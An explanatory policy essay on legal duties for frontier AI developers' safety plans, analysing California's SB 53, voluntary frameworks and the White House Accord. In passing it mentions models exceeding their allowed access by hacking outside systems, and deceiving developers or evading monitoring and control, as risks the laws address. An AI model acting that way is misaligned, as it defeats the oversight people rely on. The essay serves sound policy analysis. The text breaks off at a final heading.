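# Should the Law Require Frontier AI Developers to Publish and Follow Safety Plans?

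## What a frontier safety plan is and what a law can require of it

A frontier safety plan is a document that sets out how an AI company will find, measure and limit the most serious dangers of its most capable models. Companies began writing these plans voluntarily in 2023, under names like "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Legislators in several US states and regulators in the European Union have since made parts of this practice a legal requirement.

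### The developers and the risks

The American laws reach few companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) supplies definitions that New York later largely adopted. The Act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must write a safety plan. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

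Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have crossed the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, used estimates from May 2026 and found three models above it, all from xAI or OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since Anthropic is not on the list but writes separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53.

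The danger at issue is *catastrophic risk*, which the California act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

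Companies use different definitions in their own plans. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm" and sets a far higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to things like existential threats and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader than California's and includes large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

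Some of the hardest cases involve *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before public release or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places this stage between research in sealed-off test environments and release to outsiders, starting when employees use the model for practical work. A model at this stage may be writing the company's code and helping to train its own successor. Anthropic therefore expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) to lie mostly inside AI companies. In the California act, "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties, so a developer owes no public transparency report on a model that stays in-house, though other clauses of the act deal with internal use.

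### What a plan contains

In most plans, the company names categories of risk, sets for each a level of model ability at which the danger becomes serious, tests its models against that level, and specifies safeguards that apply if a model crosses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this arrangement "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the usual categories as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour by the models.

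The plans are less alike than this suggests. In August 2024, every plan METR had studied used capability thresholds. According to counts relayed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), nine of the twelve plans METR catalogued in 2025 did. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, eight gave conditions for halting its development, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism.

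OpenAI's framework, in its version of April 2025, is a good specimen. It tracks three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI attaches these safeguards to that threshold:

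- security controls that protect the model itself;
- protections against malicious users before external release;
- protections against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment.

To meet the requirement for internal deployment, OpenAI might argue that human and automated oversight reliably catches harmful actions, or that the system denies the model the access it would need to do damage. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

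These ratings are in use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for another model on 5 November. OpenAI also announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment.

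OpenAI relies partly on measurement and partly on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best available supporting software, because a capable attacker would get past the refusals. It decides beforehand which scores indicate a possible crossing. It can then order what it calls "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but they have no veto under the framework.

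Anyone who wants to make a safety plan binding has to check its exceptions and which parts of it are commitments. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic prints its own plans next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally, so much of what a casual reader would take for a promise is advice.

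It is also unclear which document counts. OpenAI designates a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its plan under the California act. That document's two upper tiers for cyberattack match High and Critical almost word for word. But OpenAI applies it to internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight, and if the remaining risk is too high, the consequence is that OpenAI does not deploy the model. The explicit rule about large-scale internal deployment is in the older, voluntary framework. A state lawyer could argue that the older framework counts too, because OpenAI itself describes the two documents as together setting out its practices, but it is not obvious who would win.

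### Five duties, and one developer

A law can demand five different things of a developer with a safety plan:

1. **Publish**: make the plan public.
2. **Follow**: do what the plan says.
3. **Adequacy**: have safeguards that pass a test set by someone other than the developer.
4. **Verification**: let outsiders check the developer's conduct and its safeguards.
5. **Stop**: halt the use, training or release of a model when the safeguards fail.

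They form a rough ladder, though a legislature can skip rungs.

Fennimore is an invented developer large enough to meet the California definitions. In its published plan, it commits that once a model can automate cyberattacks on well-defended targets, staff will use it only while a monitoring system watches every action it takes. In March, Fennimore finds in its own tests that a new model has this capability. In April, the company gives the model to 800 engineers for everyday coding and leaves the monitoring off because monitoring slows the work. Nobody is hurt, and the model is not on sale.

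If the law only required publication, Fennimore would have complied, because its plan is on its website. The California act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the state's Attorney General could sue if Fennimore claimed in a press release that it was following its plan. Customers, investors and journalists could hold the company to its plan if they knew what had happened, but they probably would not know, because no public report is due on an unreleased model.

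A duty to follow the plan makes the missing monitor itself a violation. In California, only the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The act leaves unclear whether 800 engineers working for a month amount to one violation or many. Fennimore could also have lawfully avoided this liability by changing its plan first. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act sets no standard for the justification. If Fennimore had deleted the commitment before handing out the model, and kept some description of how it manages risks from internal use, the Attorney General could not have sued it for breaking that commitment.

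Under an adequacy standard, a regulator could penalise Fennimore for running such a model unmonitored whatever the plan contained, or could have rejected the plan as too weak in the first place. The dispute would then be over whether the safeguards were good enough, and Fennimore might win by showing that another control served the same purpose as the monitor. California's legislature did not adopt such a standard. California State Assembly committee staff wrote that an earlier draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the enacted law still requires developers to describe how they approach a list of topics. Anthropic, which would be subject to an adequacy standard, thinks it would likely be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate.

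All of this assumes that somebody finds out. With a verification duty, an auditor or government evaluator with access to Fennimore's logs could discover that the monitor was off and report it to whomever the law names, though the auditor could not fine anyone. Without one, California depends on what the company and its staff send in:

- A large developer gives the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Fennimore would write that summary itself.
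- No incident report is due, because there was no injury and the model did not deceive its developer.
- An employee whose job is to manage such risks could go to the Attorney General under the act's protection against retaliation. An ordinary engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government to check their claims. The statute seems to give the government little means of checking, since it contains no power of inspection, and Singer and colleagues also expect the state to need a stronger system of evaluation. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York bills before enactment. Illinois kept the requirement in an act that CSIS otherwise groups with California's.

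Finally, a power to stop would let a regulator or a court order Fennimore to take the model away from its engineers, or to suspend further training, until the monitor was running. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and losing the use of its best model would do more harm. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a shutdown duty, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills of California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. A duty to follow the plan can provide a weaker version of this power. If Fennimore's own plan required it to halt development at some threshold, as OpenAI's does, the company could be punished for continuing, even though no official could order it to halt.

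### From company policy to statute

Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023, as Anthropic's version history (2026) records. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to adopt such plans, and the EU enacted its AI Act the following month. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under that act, came in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December. That month President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would displace many of them. By June 2026 Illinois had approved its bill, and others were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal executive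 order that month set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also from June, proposed a federal regime that would override state law only for the functions Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

People still disagree about whether the law should bind frontier developers to their safety plans and, if so, which of the five duties it should impose. They also disagree about who should impose them: the states, the federal government, the European Union, or several of these at once.

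## The case for leaving safety plans voluntary

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration wanted frontier developers to police themselves, and held that existing law could deal with them if they failed. It therefore turned down companies that had asked for rules. Vice President JD Vance called it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to The Tribune's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. Startup founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were happier with the hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits at companies that build AI for defence and security, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

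In March the administration sent Congress a four-page legislative framework prepared by two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. The framework would leave oversight to existing agencies (DHInsights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026) and included warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability (Holland & Knight, 2026). In the June executive order on voluntary government access to models before release, Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or permitting requirements for AI models (Alston & Bird, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

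### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main text of the voluntary approach is a 308-word agreement that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from six companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). Microsoft and Amazon have safety plans but did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

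Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
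2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

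The companies also agree to meet and establish standards and best practices.

The outside auditor is the most substantial promise here, but a limited one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, who checks whether the controls work as the company intends, with no standard for whether they are adequate. The four layers also don't include publishing a safety plan or the auditor's findings. If Fennimore, the invented developer that left its monitoring off, had signed the Accord, an auditor might well have discovered the problem and told the board committee, but the Accord would not have required that anyone outside the company be told.

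The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but they set no date or condition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law".

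It is too early to say how well the accord works. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

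### Developers know more than officials

After the September meeting Vance explained why he was wary of an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration. "Most bureaucrats just know way less about this" than the people building the products, he said, in remarks that IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield* reports. Spelled out, the argument is:

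1. Judging how dangerous a model is, and which safeguards would help, takes detailed knowledge of that model.
2. Developers have that knowledge and most officials do not.
3. Whoever knows most should decide.
4. So developers, and not officials, should decide how to make their models safe.

On the All-In podcast, Vance also told the labs that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", a remark quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. On this view, a company that asks for regulation is trying to make the government responsible for a problem the company created.

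Officials probably know less about any given model than its developer does, which is an argument against an adequacy standard. A publish-and-follow duty, however, leaves the judgement about safeguards with the developer. To find out whether Fennimore's monitor was on, a state lawyer would need access to the logs and perhaps an engineer to read them, but would not need to know how to build a monitor.

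The argument that developers know the most and so should decide is also weaker than it looks, because the people in a company who understand a danger may not be the ones in charge. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The administration itself thinks outsiders can contribute, since it invites developers to submit models for federal security review and has endorsed external auditors.

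The best reply from a defender of voluntary plans is that few commitments are as easy to check as whether a monitor is on. For example, OpenAI's threshold for a High cybersecurity rating depends partly on whether a model can attack "reasonably well-defended" targets. Somebody has to decide what that phrase means before anyone can say the company broke its plan, and a court might decide badly. I expect this to be a real problem when developers write vague commitments and a small one when they write concrete ones.

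### Rules written now may fit the wrong technology

"I don't think anybody regulates well in the middle of a panic," Vance said in the same remarks, citing COVID as the lesson. This view depends on three premises: frontier AI changes faster than legislatures can follow, lawmakers can only write rules for the technology in front of them, and bad rules are hard to repeal. If all three are true, a law passed now will lock in precautions that soon make no sense.

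Frontier AI is developing quickly. Robinson, who wants a law, puts the time between model generations at weeks. Safety plans have changed too. A law that copied the best practice of August 2024 would have required capability thresholds, but by 2025 some plans did not include them.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to a publish-and-follow duty, because the developer chooses the precautions and, in California, can replace them later. The statute does fix the definitions of who must comply and which dangers count. If someone learns to train a dangerous model with far less than 10^26 operations, California's law will not cover it, but that gap would not force anyone to take a useless precaution.

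The warning about early rules is also hard to combine with the warning about panic. The danger looks speculative before a serious incident, and the public is alarmed after one, which leaves few good times to legislate. Vance does leave room for legislation. He accepts that carefully designed regulation could improve safety, and he has said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regime so that it lasts.

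The stronger version of the argument is that companies are still learning which commitments are useful, and they can try an ambitious one more freely if failing to meet it is embarrassing rather than illegal. Once a breach can cost up to $1 million, a company's lawyers have a reason to strike out anything experimental. On this view, the Accord has the right sequence, in which companies try commitments first and the ones that work are then codified.

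But the United States has already been trying voluntary commitments for some time. Fifteen companies had made them to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024). President Biden built an executive order on those commitments. Trump repealed it on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. Anyone who defends waiting in 2026 should be able to say what evidence would justify a law.

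### Burdens on American firms help China

"We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said of AI on the day he signed the Accord. His case for regulatory restraint assumes that the United States and China are in a race that matters enormously to win, that legal duties slow American developers and cost them money, and that Chinese developers do not face the same burdens. If so, each new duty narrows the American lead.

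This reasoning has already changed policy. The White House postponed signing the June order over worries about competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The worry had some basis. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Holding a model back for 90 days could use up most of that lead, although its developer could keep training the next one in the meantime.

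Publishing and following a plan involves no such wait unless the developer writes one into the plan. Publishing also takes little extra work for companies that already produce the paperwork. Following the plan can slow a company down, as Fennimore's engineers found with monitoring, but the company chose that burden itself. The China argument against this duty therefore has to be that American companies need the freedom to break their own published promises to keep up. They can already write exceptions for that situation into their plans, as OpenAI does for when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model. The race also seems to allow some delay, since OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused some training for two weeks in 2026 without a law requiring it.

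Defenders of voluntary plans can answer that one legal duty usually leads to others. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and several bills in Congress would add testing before release and powers to shut systems down. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the auditing and data-sharing rules in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could put trade secrets at risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). His concern about who sees a developer's data is reasonable, but it is not an argument against publishing a plan that leaves out the developer's secrets. The Accord's signatories have also agreed to audits themselves.

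### Large firms will write rules that suit them

Vance said the companies' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Economists call the underlying worry regulatory capture, meaning that an industry ends up controlling the rules that were supposed to control it. The argument has these steps:

1. Lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI will lean on the largest developers for advice.
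2. Those developers will favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.
3. Such rules will protect the leaders from competition, whatever they do for safety.
4. So it is better not to write them.

There is evidence for the first step. Anthropic has proposed a federal regime, and OpenAI has published its own blueprint, whose main requirements include severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The companies also have commercial reasons to want rules. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to call for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. She also thinks the companies' safety fears are genuine. Vance said that everyone he knows regards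 Amodei as sincere and not seeking regulatory capture.

California's $500 million revenue threshold exempts small firms from writing a safety plan, and the draft Great American AI Act uses the same figure. Neither would require a plan from the "young upstart" whom Vance wants to see enter the industry. The exemption protects a company only until it grows into a serious competitor, and in California it doesn't protect a small laboratory with a rich parent, because affiliates' revenue counts. But at $500 million in revenue, the cost of writing a safety plan is unlikely to decide whether a company survives. Regulatory capture would do more damage under an adequacy standard, because the leading companies could then try to make their own methods compulsory for everyone else.

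The Accord is open to the same suspicion. Six large companies and no small developers have agreed to meet and set safety standards. After the meeting at which they signed, Vance himself warned against the biggest companies forming a "unified cartel". The best defence is that a competitor who thinks a voluntary standard is a racket can ignore it, but would have to obey a statute. That is a real advantage, although a careless competitor can ignore the standard too.

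Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, also fears what he calls a "safety cartel" but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants neither the industry nor the race with China to determine what safety means, and he points to the obligations in the EU's AI Act. The risk of capture is a reason to care about who writes the rules, but it justifies having no rules only if lawmakers cannot write them independently. The history of SB 53 only partly supports the claim that they cannot. Its authors raised the revenue threshold after opponents objected, but the change exempted smaller firms.

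### What existing law can do

Developers would still be subject to other laws if safety plans stayed voluntary. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Vance pointed to product liability, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. He also said it would be a "huge mistake" to give AI companies anything like Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Keeping developers liable is probably the most attractive part of the case, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use its superior knowledge well.

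Liability works less well for the dangers that safety plans address. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody was hurt at Fennimore, so nobody would have grounds to sue. The March framework's warning against open-ended liability is also in some tension with Vance's reliance on the courts, though he could reply that ordinary product liability has limits.

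If a company deceives its customers, the FTC can act without waiting for an injury. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* describes the FTC's case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when it scored 53 per cent on general-purpose content in independent testing. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that falsely claimed to be following its safety plan.

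The commission has been more cautious about acting on harm that has not happened yet. It set aside its own order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, partly because it found the order unduly burdened innovation. The legal blog Inside Privacy identifies this as the FTC's first action to implement the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* concludes that AI companies now have more freedom where the alleged harm is speculative or depends on misuse by someone else. Much of a safety plan's purpose is to prevent harm of this kind. The commission keeps its full authority over deception, but a developer can reduce its risk of a deception case by making fewer public claims about safety.

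## The case for a legal duty to publish a plan and follow it

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). He then convened a working group of researchers, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies manage the risks of their own models and the government gets the means to check their claims. According to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the group's recommendations emphasised transparency, incident reporting, and thresholds that can change with the technology.

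SB 53 made much of this law three months later. Committee staff at the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

### Developers hold the evidence

The argument for a legal duty to publish and follow a safety plan starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than officials do. Supporters of "trust but verify" conclude that officials should make developers share what they know. Vance uses the same fact to argue against regulation, concluding that officials should mostly stay out of the way.

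In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society open to serious harm. For example, a legislature trying to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons would want to know how much help current models give, which safeguards stop a determined user, and how much those safeguards hinder legitimate biologists. AI companies hold much of the evidence on these questions.

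Legislators can pass a disclosure law before anyone knows which safety methods work best. They name the dangers, and each developer explains how it tests for them, what it found and what it did about it. Since developers choose their own methods, the law doesn't force anyone to use a bad one, and legislators can see several approaches in use before they decide whether to require any of them.

A legal duty to follow the plan also makes the published plan more informative to officials. An official who reads a plan that the company is free to ignore learns only what the company was willing to publish. Making it illegal to break the plan gives the official more reason to believe that the company's staff follow it.

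The claim most open to doubt is that developers won't share enough unless the law makes them. The legislature conceded in its findings that the major developers had already made safety plans an industry best practice, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Competition also plausibly discourages disclosure, because a developer that publishes worrying test results when its rivals don't gives those rivals something to quote to customers. If everyone has to publish, each developer has less to lose by being candid. This reasoning applies most strongly to bad news, which officials most need to hear.

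SB 53 only partly fits its own rationale. In the act's findings, the legislature calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", yet the act lets each developer pick its own thresholds, tests and format. This may make it hard for a legislator to tell whether one company's safeguards work better than another's. Singer and colleagues say the main choices California still has to make include how detailed a plan should be, which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports. Some people who worked on their report now have a professional stake in those choices. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives developers' reports under SB 53.

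### SB 53, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places most of its requirements on large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold face fewer requirements.

| Provision | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | No | Yes |
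| Publish a basic transparency report on each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about following the plan | No | Yes |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
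| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face the act's civil penalties | No | Yes |

The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The legislature accepted that models from smaller companies might become dangerous later, and it told California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of who must comply. The department can't change the definitions itself. An earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General power to write rules, but legislators removed that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

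The act also excludes some dangers. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could already find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model, from lawful federal government activity, or from other software when the frontier model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

#### The plan

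A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety plan. The plan has to describe how the developer approaches ten things:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the plan;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
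4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the plan, including what triggers an update;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
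9. making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

Among the opening verbs, "write" means that a large developer must now have a plan, and "comply with" makes that plan binding. "Implement" overlaps with "comply with", and the penalty clause mentions only a failure to comply.

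The requirements for the plan's contents are looser, because the developer only has to describe how it *approaches* each item. The fourth item includes the word "adequacy", but the developer itself reviews whether its safeguards are adequate. A company that used no outside testers could arguably satisfy the fifth item by saying so and explaining why.

The developer has to review its plan at least once a year. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so for up to a month the public may be reading a plan the company has already replaced.

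#### Reports on models

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its plan. This last summary is probably the most useful to outsiders, who can compare what the company promised with what it says it did for a particular model. The report can form part of a "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, so it adds little paperwork.

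Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so it should still exist if the state later sues over a redacted passage.

For a model that stays inside the company, the act relies on summaries that the developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The developer can set its own "reasonable" schedule for sending them. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model without the public finding out.

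This duty has a gap. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the clause doesn't require it to make one. A duty to test models before employees use them would have to come from the developer's own plan.

#### Incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. Four kinds of event count:

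- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

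Only the deception category can apply before any harm has happened. If a thief copied a highly dangerous model but hadn't yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that once-hypothetical risks have become real, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. On the most natural reading of the act, a developer would not have to report that kind of break-in either, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way described or the damage was enormous.

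This is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, and officials could learn from them before anybody died. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the governor and legislature a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed.

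#### False statements and whistleblowers

The act bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large ones from making such statements about following their plans. The ban should cover blog posts and interviews too, because it isn't limited to the documents the act requires. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

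Since the state can't inspect a developer, its best source may often be an employee. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to deal with it. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting. They need reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but not proof.

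The rules for a retaliation case favour the employee. Suppose a safety researcher reports a missing safeguard and loses her job a month later. She has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

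A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

### Why a broken promise is now enforceable

Before laws like SB 53, a developer that broke a published safety commitment mainly risked embarrassment. A member of the public who had only read the plan would usually have had no contract to enforce. A regulator could have alleged deception, as the Federal Trade Commission did against Workado, but it would have needed a misleading claim that mattered to customers. A company that quietly stopped following its plan might have given the regulator little basis for a case, especially if the plan contained phrases like "we aim to".

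California's SB 53 changes what the state has to prove by making a large developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" a violation in itself. The Attorney General must show what the plan required and that the company did something else, but doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the promise, that anyone was hurt, or that the company meant to break it. The good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not breaches of the plan, although a court might treat an honest mistake as less severe when it sets the penalty.

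The act also makes it harder to avoid liability by staying silent. A company could once take an inconvenient voluntary plan off its website, but a large developer in California must always have a plan that addresses each of the ten topics.

The plan must still contain a promise clear enough for a court to tell whether the developer broke it. If Fennimore's plan had said only that it "applies monitoring as appropriate", the Attorney General would have to argue about what monitoring was appropriate, and the legislature gave the court no standard for deciding that.

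### What New York changes

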